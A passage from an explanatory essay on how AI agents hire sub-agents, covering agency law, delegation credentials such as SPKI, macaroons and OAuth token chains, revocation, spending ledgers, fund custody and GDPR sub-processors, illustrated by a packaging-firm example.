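Under section 2350 of the California Civil Code, an agent who employs a sub-agent without authority becomes the sub-agent's principal, and the original principal "has no connection" with the sub-agent. Bowstead gives the example of an owner who hires an agent to transport goods to a foreign market. The agent secretly passes the whole job to a sub-agent. The owner owes the sub-agent nothing for the work, even if he has not yet paid the agent.

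This rule works for the purchasing consultancy because the consultancy can be a principal. If it had no authority to appoint a design company for its client, the design company must claim its fee from the consultancy. A program cannot be anyone's principal, so applying the rule to A would leave B's company without a customer if the firm has no connection with it. A court is therefore likely to treat the contract as the firm's, at least where B's company had no reason to suspect that A had exceeded its authority. The UNCITRAL model law would give the same result, since it attributes the action to the person using the system.

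Apparent authority can also bind a principal who never consented. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, requires the party claiming apparent agency to prove that the supposed principal caused the belief that someone was its agent, that the party relied on that belief to its detriment, and that the reliance was reasonable. So if the client told design companies that the consultancy handled all its packaging, including the choice of designers, the client might have to pay a company that the consultancy hired against the client's orders.

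An AI agent's assurance that it may hire should count for no more than a human agent's. The firm may still have contributed to an outsider's belief that A has this authority, for instance by giving A a company email address and telling suppliers to accept orders from it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes records that let an outsider verify who authorised an AI agent and under what conditions. If such records become common, an outsider who ignored one showing that A needed approval would probably struggle to prove that it relied on A reasonably.

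The principal can also ratify an unauthorised hire, which means approving it afterwards. Ratification has the same effect as advance permission, but the principal needs to know what it is approving. In *Barnard v Coffin*, a Massachusetts case that Tiffany discusses, a landowner employed brokers to find offers, and they used a man called Ochs. A buyer offered Ochs more than $22 an acre, but Ochs reported only $10 to the brokers, who honestly passed this figure on to the owner. The owner signed the deed knowing that Ochs had made the sale.

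Judge Field explained that the owner's signature could have made Ochs his agent if the owner had understood that the brokers had hired Ochs on his behalf. But if the owner thought Ochs was the brokers' own helper, he had only agreed that they could use one, and he could still claim the missing money from them.

The same distinction applies to invoices. If the firm's manager reads the invoice line "B: package design, $3,000", approves it and uses the design, the firm has probably ratified the hire of B. The manager has not approved D, who is not named on the invoice. Ratification is less clear if accounting software pays the invoice automatically, because the payment shows that the amount was within some limit but is poor evidence that anybody knew about the hire and accepted it.

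### The test applied to A's copies, B and D

A can easily justify using its three copies if they only request quotes for boxes that A has already specified. The task is mechanical, no new person joins the chain, and such helpers are a normal part of these products. A would need a stronger justification to let the copies choose suppliers or place orders. If the firm had instructed A not to start copies, A could not use them even to request quotes.

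It is doubtful that A could appoint B. Designing a package takes judgment, so the exception for mechanical acts does not apply. No law prevents A from designing one itself, and there was no emergency. A's best argument is that the firm could not order printed boxes without a design, which would make the hire incidental to the task. That argument fails if the firm had already sent finished artwork. If it had not, a custom among packaging buyers of commissioning designers would support A. Without such a custom, A should have asked the firm first. Even then, the firm would probably have to pay B's company, unless that company knew or should have suspected that A was exceeding its instructions.

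If B's company is a contractor that promised a finished design, it can normally hire D, because it is performing its own contract and not exercising the firm's authority. The firm could have prevented this by requiring B's company to do the work itself.

If B's company is the firm's agent, it needed the firm's consent or one of the other grounds to ask D's company to negotiate with printers. Negotiation is not mechanical, and nothing in the example suggests an emergency or an established custom. A's permission would help only if the firm had given A power to grant it. The letter of July 1868 let Gilman and Co. appoint an agent in Japan, but the passage about Nagasaki did not allow that agent to appoint another. Similarly, permission for A to hire B does not by itself allow B's company to bring in D's. D's company would be the agent of B's company alone unless the firm later ratified the appointment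 or had led D's company to believe that B's company could make it.

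## Limiting further delegation and withdrawing authority

A firm that lets its AI agent hire others can still limit how far the hiring goes, and can later withdraw the permission. It does both through instructions and through credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that open an account or authorise a payment. Instructions affect what an agent may legally do, while credentials affect what it can do on other companies' computers. Changing one does not change the other, so the firm needs to keep them consistent.

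### Four rules about further hiring

The strictest rule bars every agent from hiring another. In the packaging example, A would have to design the packaging itself or go back to the firm. The firm would always know who had its drawings and its money, but it would lose the benefit of any specialist A could have found.

A second option is to allow one step of delegation, where A may hire B but B may not hire D. This suits a firm that wants a direct contract with every company working on its order, because A's hires are legally the firm's own. B's company may charge more or refuse the job if it normally relies on D.

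The firm could instead set a fixed depth. With a limit of two steps, D could work on the design but could not hire anyone. This still lets agents hire specialists, but the firm has to guess the right depth in advance, and the rule doesn't limit how many agents work at each level. If A and each AI agent it hires can hire ten others, a depth of two allows 10 + 100 = 110 downstream agents. A depth limit therefore also needs a cap on the number of hires.

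The most permissive rule allows sub-delegation to any depth, provided the firm learns of each hire before the work starts and has time to object. This suits long jobs whose needs nobody can foresee, but it depends on a person reading the notices. Blycha and colleagues point out that a group of AI agents that copies itself can raise questions faster than anyone can review them. They would limit the rate of questions across the group and suspend further copying when the group exceeds that limit. They would also forbid an AI agent to approve a request from a copy it made.

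A firm can set different rules for different tasks. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits on irreversible steps, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. On that basis, the firm could let B pass sketching work to D with notice, but let only A place an order with a printer.

### Why the designers of SPKI chose yes or no

Engineers had a similar argument in the 1990s while designing the Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), a system of digital certificates. An SPKI certificate is a signed statement that the holder of a particular cryptographic key may take a specific action, such as reading a file. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) describes three camps in the working group.

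The first camp wanted no control over delegation. A holder who is not allowed to delegate can lend someone the private key, or run a service that signs requests on the other person's behalf. A ban would therefore fail, and might encourage people to be careless with their keys.

The second camp wanted each certificate to say yes or no to further delegation. Its example was the US Commerce Department, which might authorise manufacturers to declare their own encryption software exportable. The department would want a legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would not let manufacturers pass the permission on. The third camp wanted a number, to control how far a permission could spread.

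The group chose a yes-or-no setting for whether a holder could delegate further. Its original design had set a number of levels, but nobody could predict the right number. Someone might need to create a temporary key for a laptop, for example, which would use up a level. Limiting depth was also a poor way to control spread, because it didn't limit how many others each holder could delegate to. The group accepted that a holder could get round a "no" by lending out their private key, but assumed that most people would value the key too much to lend it, or that it would be locked in hardware.

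The assumption that people will guard a secret is less convincing for AI agents, which may disclose one because a message asks for it urgently. Keeping the key in hardware is a better safeguard, but even then A could send B's requests under its own name. A technical ban can stop A from giving B a separate credential, but not from paying B for advice and acting on it, so the firm also has to tell A that it may not hire other agents.

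A yes-or-no setting cannot enforce all four rules either. If A's certificate allows delegation, A can give B a certificate that also allows it, and B can do the same for D. The firm can enforce a one-step rule by configuring A to issue only certificates that prohibit delegation, because A is the firm's own software, but it has no such control over B.

SPKI combines two certificates into a chain only if the recipient of the first issued the second and the first allowed delegation. The last holder then gets only the permissions and time period common to both. Suppose A may order boxes and labels between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and gives B a certificate to order labels and ink between noon and 8 p.m. B can order only labels, and only between noon and 5 p.m.

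### A credential that can only get narrower

The overlap rule is an example of attenuation, which means passing on a credential with the same powers as the original or fewer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to do this without asking the issuer for a new credential each time. The method uses a keyed hash, which computes a short string, called a signature, from a message and a secret key. Someone who has only the message and the signature cannot work out the key.

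Suppose the firm has an account with an online printer. The printer creates a credential for A with a random identifier, N, and calculates the first signature from N and its secret key, K. Before passing the credential to B, A adds a restriction and calculates a new signature, using the old signature as the key. A sends B the identifier, the restriction and the new signature, but keeps the old signature to itself. B repeats the procedure for D.

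| Holder | Restrictions on the credential | Signature the holder receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | s₀ = H(K, N) |
| B | No order above $3,000 | s₁ = H(s₀, "no order above $3,000") |
| D | No order above $3,000; no order above $1,000 | s₂ = H(s₁, "no order above $1,000") |

When D places an order, the printer starts from K and N and repeats the calculation for each restriction in turn. It accepts the order only if the result matches D's signature and the order satisfies every restriction. If D deletes the $1,000 restriction, the printer's calculation ends at s₁, which D does not have and cannot work out from s₂. D can add "no order above $5,000", but the $1,000 restriction still applies.

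A restriction can also limit the credential to certain times or network addresses, or require proof from someone else. For example, A could require B to obtain fresh confirmation, from a separate service, that the firm has not withdrawn the credential.

Macaroons have two weaknesses that matter in a long chain. Verifying the signature requires K, which only the printer knows, so B cannot check that A's credential is genuine before starting work. And anyone who obtains a macaroon can use it unless a restriction ties it to a particular user or device. Attenuation limits what D can do with the credential, but does not settle whether B was allowed to bring in D. The limits in this example also apply to each order separately, so orders that each stay within the limits can still add up to too much.

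### Recording the chain

Other designs record who authorised whom. Many build on OAuth, a system that can let a calendar service read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes three linked tokens. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the AI agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two. It can include limits on the task, and it should have an expiry time or an address where a recipient can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

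The same paper suggests a way to carry limits from one AI agent to the next. A project-management agent describes its permissions in ordinary language to an accounting agent, which replies with the exact access it thinks it has, such as reading two columns of one dataset. The user or the project-management agent then approves the reply. This could catch a misunderstanding before any work begins, but the accounting agent's company may still have to enforce the limit on its own system.

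*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an existing internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines how to swap one OAuth token for another. The authorisation server can issue a token with a record of the current actor and, nested inside it, the earlier ones. If D places an order for the firm, the token can list the firm as the party D acts for, D as the current actor, and B and A as earlier actors.

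Under the standard, the earlier actors are "informational only", so this is not proof of a chain of authority. A service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the current actor and the token's main contents. If the printer had banned B, it could see from the record that B was involved, but it could not refuse D for that reason. Another field, "may_act", is closer to a permission to delegate, because it can specify who may become the actor. The firm could name B there, and the server could then refuse to issue a token to anyone else.

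Several authors proposed additions in 2026 as Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months and are not yet standards. Two of the drafts improve the record. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that the nested record identifies the actors but omits the limits set at each hand-off, and that the server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating AI agent. They add an ordered list of delegation records. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the delegation path, which differ partly in how much of it they disclose.

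Other drafts let an AI agent create a narrower token for the next agent. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) allows this only if the holder has authority to delegate and stays within the original token's limits on depth and lifetime. The token can specify which tools the recipient may use and with what values. Li's draft (2026) also lets a program create subordinate tokens with fewer permissions, and its July version includes a maximum delegation depth. Both drafts therefore return to the numerical limit that the SPKI group abandoned. Such a limit is probably easier to choose for a single short task than for a certificate that someone may use for years.

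Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, requires each link in a delegation chain to keep or reduce the permissions and expiry time of the previous link. The service checks every link and rejects the whole chain if any breaks this rule. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) has the same basic requirement, and the service can check it without contacting an authorisation server.

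Neil (2026) pointed out a gap in these checks when reviewing Niyikiza's draft on the working group's mailing list. Creating a narrower token does not cancel the broader one it came from. Neil asked what would stop an AI agent at the end of the chain from sending the broader token back to an AI agent higher up. Niyikiza's design requires whoever uses a tool to prove possession of the key named in the last token, so the risk probably depends on whether AI agents demand the same proof from one another. Macaroons avoid this problem because A never gives B the earlier signature.

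### Permission ceilings and rules for copies

Blycha and colleagues would put these limits in a legal document that software can also enforce. An AI agent that starts another could give it only a credential within its own "permission ceiling", their term for the upper limit on a credential. The new AI agent's acts would go on a record that the responsible person can read.

The deployer would also write a replication policy before any copying starts. It would state whether and why an AI agent may copy itself, how many copies it may make and to what depth, and which models and machines they may run on. It would also set each copy's spending limit and how long its credential lasts. The policy needs to cap the number of copies because a depth limit alone doesn't restrict how many an agent can make at each level. For example, the firm could let A make three copies that may ask for quotes for one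 day, and forbid those copies to make more.

The policy works only where other companies take part. Under the proposal, a copy that A made outside the policy would have no valid credential, and participating suppliers would refuse to deal with it. But Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot prevent someone from copying a freely downloadable model onto other hardware. The design also needs a register of AI agents and technical specifications that do not yet exist, so for now a firm would have to enforce such a policy within its own systems.

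### What a valid credential leaves unproved

A valid credential shows that a certain key signed it, that it has not expired and that it covers the requested action. As in the case of Alice, the bank's payments agent, the credential does not show which company answers for the AI agent or whether anyone validly granted the authority the agent appears to have.

Suppose a junior employee may commit the firm to no more than $2,000 but has the password for issuing credentials, and she issues A a credential for $10,000. The printer's computer will accept it, although she had no actual authority to grant that much. The firm may still have to pay on the basis of apparent authority, because putting her in charge of credentials may have led the printer to reasonably believe she had the power. The signature would be only part of the evidence for that.

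Credentials and legal authority can also differ lower down the chain. B can give D a credential for $1,000, well within its own $3,000 limit, and every technical check will succeed. But if B's company is the firm's agent and had no permission to appoint D's company, the appointment is still unauthorised. A missing credential does not prove a lack of authority either, because the firm's manager might have agreed by telephone that B's company could appoint D's.

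Approvals in office chat have a similar weakness. Blycha and colleagues describe a link between Slack, a workplace messaging service, and software that confines AI agents. A team member can approve an agent's request for more access by replying to a message, and the software changes the permission. That doesn't establish that the team member had power to bind the company, and a court might have to decide that later. Most firms could settle the question with a short written list of who may approve what.

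### When authority ends

A principal ends an agent's actual authority by withdrawing consent. Under section 210 of the Indian Contract Act, when an agent's authority ends, so does the authority of every sub-agent it appointed. Under section 208, the termination takes effect for the agent only when the agent learns of it, and for outsiders only when they learn of it.

In the packaging example, switching off A does not end the role of B's company, because the firm hired that company directly and has to tell it that its role is over. If B's company is the firm's agent and D's company is a sub-agent of B's company, dismissing B's company also ends the authority of D's company, although D's company needs to hear about the dismissal.

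If B's company is a contractor, the firm has to cancel a contract rather than withdraw authority, and cancelling may cost it money. In that case, only B's company can cancel the work of D's company. A substitute agent works directly for the principal, as Alt did for De Bussche, so dismissing Gilman and Co. would probably not have ended Alt's authority.

Apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a husband had led a trader to believe that his wife could buy on his credit. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but the trader did not know and kept supplying her, so the husband had to pay for the goods. Similarly, if the packaging firm has told printers to accept orders from A and later withdraws A's authority, an order from a copy of A that is still running can bind the firm to any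 printer that does not know of the withdrawal.

Blycha and colleagues think that letters and emails are too slow for withdrawing an AI agent's authority when the agent deals with many companies at once. They propose sending the withdrawal directly to each company's system and using a contract term that treats an entry in a shared record as notice. The term would bind only companies that had signed it, and a rule for everyone else would require legislation.

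### What a slow withdrawal costs

Software can cancel a credential together with every credential derived from it. Blycha and colleagues' design does this, so the firm need not find and stop each downstream agent separately. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another Internet-Draft, also provides for cancellation that passes down the chain in real time. But a supplier that does not know about the cancellation will keep accepting the credential until it expires, so the expiry time limits how long a cancelled credential can cause harm.

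The firm can estimate its exposure by multiplying the rate of spending a credential allows by the time it remains valid after withdrawal. At $50 a minute, a credential that lasts another 60 minutes puts $3,000 at risk, which is as much as A agreed to pay B, while one that lasts another five minutes puts $250 at risk. An hour is a realistic lifetime, since a sample token in the IETF standard lasts that long.

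These figures assume that the firm withdraws authority immediately after the credential is renewed. If withdrawal is equally likely at any moment, the average exposure is half as much. A lower rate also reduces exposure. For example, a limit of $5 a minute would cap spending on the credential at $300 in an hour. The calculation excludes orders placed before the withdrawal, which still bind the firm if they were authorised at the time.

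Short lifetimes also have drawbacks. A five-minute credential needs 288 renewals a day, compared with 24 for a one-hour credential, and legitimate work stops if the renewal service fails for six minutes. Ellison and colleagues suggest choosing the interval by asking how long you are willing to let people act on a statement you know is false. They think the answer in business will probably depend on the expected loss. By that test, a credential that lets an agent pay invoices should expire much sooner than one that only lets it read a price list.

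A supplier can also consult a list of cancelled credentials. With early lists, an attacker could keep using a cancelled credential by preventing the latest list from reaching the supplier. The SPKI group therefore required each list to have fixed dates and allowed no replacement before it expired. Suppliers always knew whether their list was current, but a withdrawal made just after one list came out had to wait for the next. For urgent cases, the group provided a way to check a credential at each request. This removes the delay, but the supplier has to be online and somebody has to run the checking service.

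Narrowing an agent's authority is sometimes better than withdrawing it completely. If boxes are already on the press, stopping everything might waste the whole order. Blycha and colleagues would allow the deployer to narrow an AI agent's powers, so the firm could stop A from placing new orders but let it arrange delivery of the old one. They also propose recording when the legal authority ended and when the software stopped, so the firm could measure the delay and allow for it when setting the next expiry time.

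None of these controls protects the firm from a supplier that never checks credentials. If a printer accepts orders by email, the $250 estimate has no effect on it, so the firm has to tell the printer directly.

In the packaging example, the firm should cancel the payment credentials first and then get A's list of everyone it has hired. If the firm switches A off before getting the list, it may lose its only record of B. It should then notify B's company and every supplier it told to accept A's orders. The firm may not know how to reach D's company, so its contract with B's company should require B's company to pass on a stop notice within a fixed time.

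## Handing over money, data and credentials

Cancelling a credential stops further spending but does not bring back the money, drawings or passwords the firm has already handed over. How much the firm can get back depends largely on whether the companies holding them have kept them separate from their own property and recorded where they went.

### The duties to separate and to account

Unless the principal agrees otherwise, section 8.12 of the Restatement requires an agent to keep the principal's property separate from everyone else's and not to let it look like the agent's own. The agent must also keep accounts of what it receives and pays out for the principal. Under section 8.05, the agent may not use the principal's property or confidential information for its own purposes or those of a third party.

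The Nebraska Supreme Court (1937) repeated the rule that an agent who admits receiving the principal's money has to show that it disposed of the money properly. So if B's company is the firm's agent and admits receiving the $3,000, the firm does not have to prove where the money went.

The court in *Walker Land and Cattle Co. v. Daub* quoted a comment from an earlier Restatement that an agent's accounts should show the persons involved, the dates and the amounts, and that the agent should take the receipts customary in business. An AI agent's log will normally have the dates and amounts, but it may list a wallet address or the name of another AI agent where the firm needs the name of a company.

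These duties bind B's company if it is the firm's agent, and they would bind the purchasing consultancy. They cannot bind A, but the firm should still set A up to keep proper accounts, since the firm may need them to prove its own claims.

Under an older rule, which English law still generally follows, a sub-agent accounts only to the agent who employed it, so the principal has to go through that agent. The court in *De Bussche v Alt* avoided this rule by treating Alt as a substitute agent. Section 3.15 of the Restatement makes the sub-agent an agent of the principal as well. Suppose D's company is a sub-agent and holds $1,000 for deposits to printers. Under the older rule, only B's company could demand an account of that money from D's company, but under section 3.15 the firm could also demand one directly.

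### Claims when a company in the middle fails

If B's company becomes insolvent, its creditors share what it owns, but they have no right to property it was holding for somebody else. The firm is therefore much better off if it still owns the $3,000 than if B's company merely owes it that amount. If B's company is a contractor that took payment in advance, the money became the company's when it was received, and the firm is just one of many creditors.

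The firm can claim its property for as long as the firm can identify either the property or what B's company exchanged it for. Lawyers call this identification tracing. If B's company spent $500 of the firm's money on special card for the boxes, the firm can claim the card. But a supplier that took the money honestly, in return for goods or work, can normally keep it. So if D's company has done $1,000 of design work and knew of no wrongdoing, the firm can't recover that $1,000 from it.

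Tracing becomes harder when an agent mixes the principal's property with its own. In *Yates v. Arden* (1838), the Circuit Court for the District of Columbia put the burden of separating mixed goods on the agent, and treated the whole as the principal's if the agent could not separate them. That is fair to an agent who caused the mixing, but it would be hard on the agent's other creditors, who had no part in it.

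When an agent mixes a principal's money with its own in a bank account, courts commonly limit the principal's claim on the account to the lowest balance it reached after the money went in. Suppose B's company pays the firm's $3,000 into an account that already holds $5,000 of its own. It spends all but $1,200 on wages and rent, then receives $10,000 from another customer and fails. Courts usually assume that an agent spends its own money first, so the $1,200 belongs to the firm. The firm has no claim to the later $10,000 because it came from somebody else. The firm can take the $1,200 and claim the other $1,800 as an ordinary debt. If ordinary creditors receive 10 cents in the dollar, the firm ends up with $1,380. It would have recovered $3,000 from an untouched separate account, but only $300 as an ordinary creditor of an insolvent contractor.

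### Four ways to fund a downstream agent

The firm can avoid much of this trouble by choosing carefully how B gets its money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, lists several arrangements in one payment standard alone, including escrow, subscriptions and prepaid accounts. Four basic methods cover most of the arrangements a firm is likely to meet.

Payment on delivery is safest for the firm. The firm keeps the $3,000 until it has the design, so B's company carries the risk in the meantime. A supplier that does not trust an unknown AI agent to pay may insist on escrow, where a third party holds the money until the work is done.

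Software can run the escrow too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes two ways of paying AI agents over x402. In a direct payment, the money goes to the agent's wallet at once, so the client has nothing to withhold. In an escrow payment, a shared program on the blockchain holds the money, then deducts fees and releases the rest to the provider. The program pools the money for every job, so the firm can identify the sum recorded for its own job but not particular dollars.

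*TrustedARI* (2026) adapts escrow to work whose price nobody knows in advance. The client deposits the most it expects to pay, and neither side can withdraw the deposit alone. After the work, the program pays a fee based on proof of use and refunds the rest. However, the survey of agent commerce warns that the documents for one standard from the cryptocurrency company OKX describe escrow and disputes inconsistently. Before relying on escrow, a firm should check who decides that the work is finished.

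A capped mandate lets B draw on the firm's own account up to a limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with signed records. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that a user who will be away signs "open" mandates to authorise a shopping agent in advance. "Closed" mandates then tie the authorisation to a specific purchase. Together with the receipts, these mandates give the firm evidence to dispute a purchase that broke its limits, but they do not help it recover money that B spent badly within those limits.

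With a prefunded account, the firm sets aside $3,000 for B to spend. Fireblocks, a company that provides digital-asset accounts, recommends a separate account for each AI agent and a cap on spending per period, and compares the result to a set of corporate cards. Separate accounts prevent someone who takes over one agent from reaching another agent's funds. If the account is the firm's and B only has power to spend from it, the firm can withdraw the balance whenever it likes, but if the firm has transferred the money to an account belonging to B's company, it may have to rely on tracing to recover it.

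A shared credential is the simplest method and the worst for custody. The firm gives B its login for the printer's website, or its card number, and B can pass it on to D. Every order then looks like the firm's own. The firm cannot cut off B without cutting off A and everyone else who uses the login. An attenuated credential is better because it can carry a separate limit for each holder.

The table assumes that B's company fails after spending $1,000 of a $3,000 budget.

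| Method | Where the unspent money is | What the firm can identify | What the firm can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on delivery | With the firm or in escrow | The whole price | All $3,000, subject to the escrow terms |
| Capped mandate | In the firm's account | Each purchase and the unused limit | $2,000 never left; the rest only if a purchase broke the mandate or the seller owes a refund |
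| Prefunded account | In an account set aside for B | The balance and each payment | $2,000 if the account is the firm's; possibly much less if it belongs to B's company |
| Shared credential | In the firm's general account | Total spending, but not who spent it | Whatever is left, with no separate limit on B's spending |

Payment on delivery suits B's design because the firm can inspect it before paying. A capped mandate is probably the best fit for A's box orders, since nobody knows in advance which supplier A will choose.

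### When separate limits add up to too much

Agents can exceed a total spending limit even when each stays within its own. Suppose A has a $10,000 limit and gives each of its three copies a $4,000 limit, so that any of them can accept a good offer. Every order passes its own check, but together the copies can spend $12,000. If A has also promised B $3,000, the firm's exposure is $15,000.

Attenuation does not catch this, because it compares each credential only with the one it came from. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an existing identity system that passes a dollar limit down a chain of AI agents. The limit applies to each token separately and is not a running balance, so somebody else has to track the total. The paper also cites a study that documented 63 budget overruns in working systems.

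Leaving B aside, A could divide the $10,000 among its copies, giving one $4,000 and the others $3,000 each. The limits then add up to what A has. But a copy that finds a $5,000 bargain cannot take it, even if the other copies have spent nothing.

A shared ledger is more flexible. The copies draw on one balance, and each must reserve money before it places an order. If the balance is $10,000 and two copies reserve $4,000 each, the ledger rejects a third request for $4,000 because only $2,000 is left. Without reservations, two copies could check the balance at the same moment and both spend the same money. A copy should also reserve the highest possible charge, since the cost of some services is known only afterwards.

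*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an Internet-Draft, applies the same idea to delegation. When one AI agent gives another a budget, it transfers part of its own balance, so the same money cannot be in both balances. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system, reserves each new agent's limit out of its parent's remaining budget and charges the parent for everything the new agent spends. The agents below a parent cannot together spend more than the parent could, however many there are.

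Lost messages create a subtler problem. Suppose the first copy sends its $4,000 order and hears nothing back. If the ledger gives up after a minute and releases the $4,000, the third copy can spend it. The supplier may then confirm the original order, and the firm owes $12,000 after all. Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep the money unavailable until someone establishes what happened. Their ledger has to satisfy this equation at all times:

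available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

"In transit" is money on its way from one agent to another, and "quarantined" is money that an agent may already have spent. If the second copy has paid for its order while the first order is still in doubt, the $10,000 issued is split into $2,000 available, $4,000 quarantined and $4,000 committed. Proof that the supplier never accepted the first order would make the quarantined money available again. If nobody can ever establish whether the supplier accepted it, the ledger records the money as forfeited. The firm may lose the use of $4,000 over an order the supplier never accepted, but it will not overspend.

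Zhu and Wang tested the method with formal models and by deliberately crashing two programs that shared a budget. The limit held in every sequence of failures they tried, and their tests caught a faulty version that refunded money after a timeout. The method assumes that every payment goes through a gateway that checks the ledger.

Schrock similarly requires everyone who can spend from a budget to use the same store of records. A's copies can do this easily because they all run for the firm. B's and D's companies may refuse to connect to the firm's ledger, in which case the firm has to give each of them a fixed sum. It also has to give a fixed sum to any agent that must keep working when it loses its connection, because Zhu and Wang prove that if several disconnected agents can spend the same dollar, two of them could both spend it.

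### Why copied data cannot be returned

B's company no longer has the $3,000 once it repays it, but it may still have copies of the product drawings after sending them back, and so may D's company. B's company can promise to delete its copies, but the firm can't reliably check backups or the records of whichever company hosts the model behind B. B's company can also repay the firm with any $3,000, but it can't substitute other drawings for the firm's.

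A password is also easy to copy, but the firm can make every copy useless by changing the password. It cannot do that with drawings of an upcoming product or its customers' home addresses.

The useful safeguards therefore apply before disclosure. For example, A can send B the product's dimensions without the full drawings. The firm can also keep a running total of what it has disclosed. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that sits between AI agents and a database and keeps one shared record of the data exposed to an agent and all those below it. Without a shared record, three copies of an agent could each retrieve a harmless-looking third of a customer list. The record covers only agents that descend from the same original authorisation, so a second authorisation for the same user starts a new count. In the prototype, a person must also approve each delegation.

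If an agent and its helper request the same fact from *FactGate*, the ledger counts it once. This makes sense for A and its copies, which all belong to the firm. If the helper were D, a single count would understate the risk, because each additional company that has the drawings could leak them.

### How EU law protects securities in a chain of custodians

Financial regulators have dealt with chains like this for years. In the EU, an investment fund must entrust its shares and bonds to a depositary, usually a bank. The depositary often passes them to a custodian in another country, which may use a custodian of its own.

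The fraud run by the American broker Bernard Madoff, which collapsed in December 2008, showed how badly delegating custody could go wrong. According to a European Commission proposal on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, one fund that invested through Madoff lost about €1.4 billion. Its depositary had delegated custody to Madoff's own firm, while Madoff was also the fund's manager and the broker who supposedly bought its securities. The firm responsible for confirming that the securities existed was therefore the one that claimed to have bought them. In a separate assessment, the European Commission (2012) noted that no securities corresponded to the investments.

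EU rules at the time did not specify when a depositary for retail funds could delegate custody. In an announcement reproduced by Mondo Visione, the commissioner Charlie McCreevy pointed to the stricter rules then under discussion for other funds, such as hedge funds. Those rules became the Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive (AIFMD), the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/61/EU* (2011).

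Article 21(11) lets a depositary delegate the safekeeping of assets but none of its other functions, such as monitoring the fund's cash. The depositary must have an objective reason to delegate, choose the custodian carefully and keep monitoring it. A custodian of securities must be under financial supervision and have minimum capital, and an outside auditor must periodically check that it has the securities. The custodian must keep clients' assets apart from its own and the depositary's, and may not use them without the fund's consent. If the custodian delegates in turn, the same conditions apply.

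More detailed regulations require the depositary to compare its records with those of each delegate "as often as necessary" (Better Regulation, 2020). According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the contracts must also let the depositary identify every entity in the chain and check the quantities each has recorded. A parallel provision for retail funds requires the custodian to protect clients' assets from its creditors if it becomes insolvent (reproduced by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator).

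Under article 21(12), a depositary must replace lost securities with identical ones or pay their value, even if a custodian lost them. Its main defence is that the loss resulted from an external event it could not reasonably have controlled or avoided. Under article 21(13), the depositary remains liable when it delegates unless it proves that it met all the conditions for delegation and that a written contract transferred the liability to the custodian and allowed the fund to claim. The fund must also have expressly agreed to the transfer in writing, for an objective reason.

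The EU has since amended the directive, giving member states until 16 April 2026 to implement the changes, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/927* (2024). The law firm Simmons & Simmons (2025) explains that the conditions for delegating custody remain, except that the duty of care in choosing a custodian no longer applies to certain central securities depositories.

### More claims than shares in *Dole Food*

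Honest record-keeping at every level can still produce two claims to the same property. In *In re Dole Food Company, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2017), Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware had to decide how to distribute a settlement to former shareholders of the fruit company Dole. They had received $13.50 a share when Dole went private on 1 November 2013, and the settlement gave them another $2.74 a share plus interest. The class comprised 36,793,758 shares, but claimants submitted apparently valid claims for 49,164,415, which was 12,370,657 too many.

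The Depository Trust Company (DTC) holds most American shares and keeps a central ledger of how many each bank and broker has. The banks and brokers keep their own records of which customer owns what. At the time, trades took three days to reach DTC's ledger, and more than 32 million Dole shares changed hands in the last three days before the deal closed. Until a trade reached the ledger, DTC still listed the seller's broker as the holder, so both that broker and the buyer could claim for the same share.

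Short selling added to the excess. A short seller borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy one back later for less. Traders had sold about 2.9 million Dole shares short by 31 October. Brokers could lend a customer's shares without the customer knowing, so both the customer and the person who bought the shares from the short seller could claim for them in good faith.

The settlement administrator matched the largest claims against DTC's ledger, but this removed only 48,758 shares from the excess. It then wrote to 127 banks and brokers, of which 18 replied, and to 78 of the largest claimants, of whom 17 replied. Laster concluded that finding the true owners was not practical because it would require records from more than 800 banks and brokers. Paying every claimant would have given about a quarter of the money to people with no right to it.

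Laster instead approved payment through DTC's ledger, the route the original $13.50 had taken, and left the banks and brokers to resolve their own customers' claims. DTC's base fee was $2,250, whereas the claims process had already cost $180,323.95. In a footnote, Laster suggested that distributed ledgers, which keep several current copies of one complete record, might prevent the problem. They would help with slow trades, but with borrowed shares only if somebody recorded each loan.

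A's three copies could create the same confusion with money if each showed a different supplier its genuine credential for $4,000.

### Personal data and sub-processors

Suppose the firm wants to send sample boxes to 200 customers, and A gives B the customers' names and home addresses for the labels. B passes the list to D. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs both hand-offs. The firm is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. B's company is a processor, which handles the data for the firm, and D's company is a sub-processor.

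Under article 28(2) of the GDPR, a processor may not engage another processor without the controller's written authorisation. Article 28(4) requires the first processor to impose the same data protection obligations on the second by contract, and makes the first liable to the controller if the second fails to meet them.

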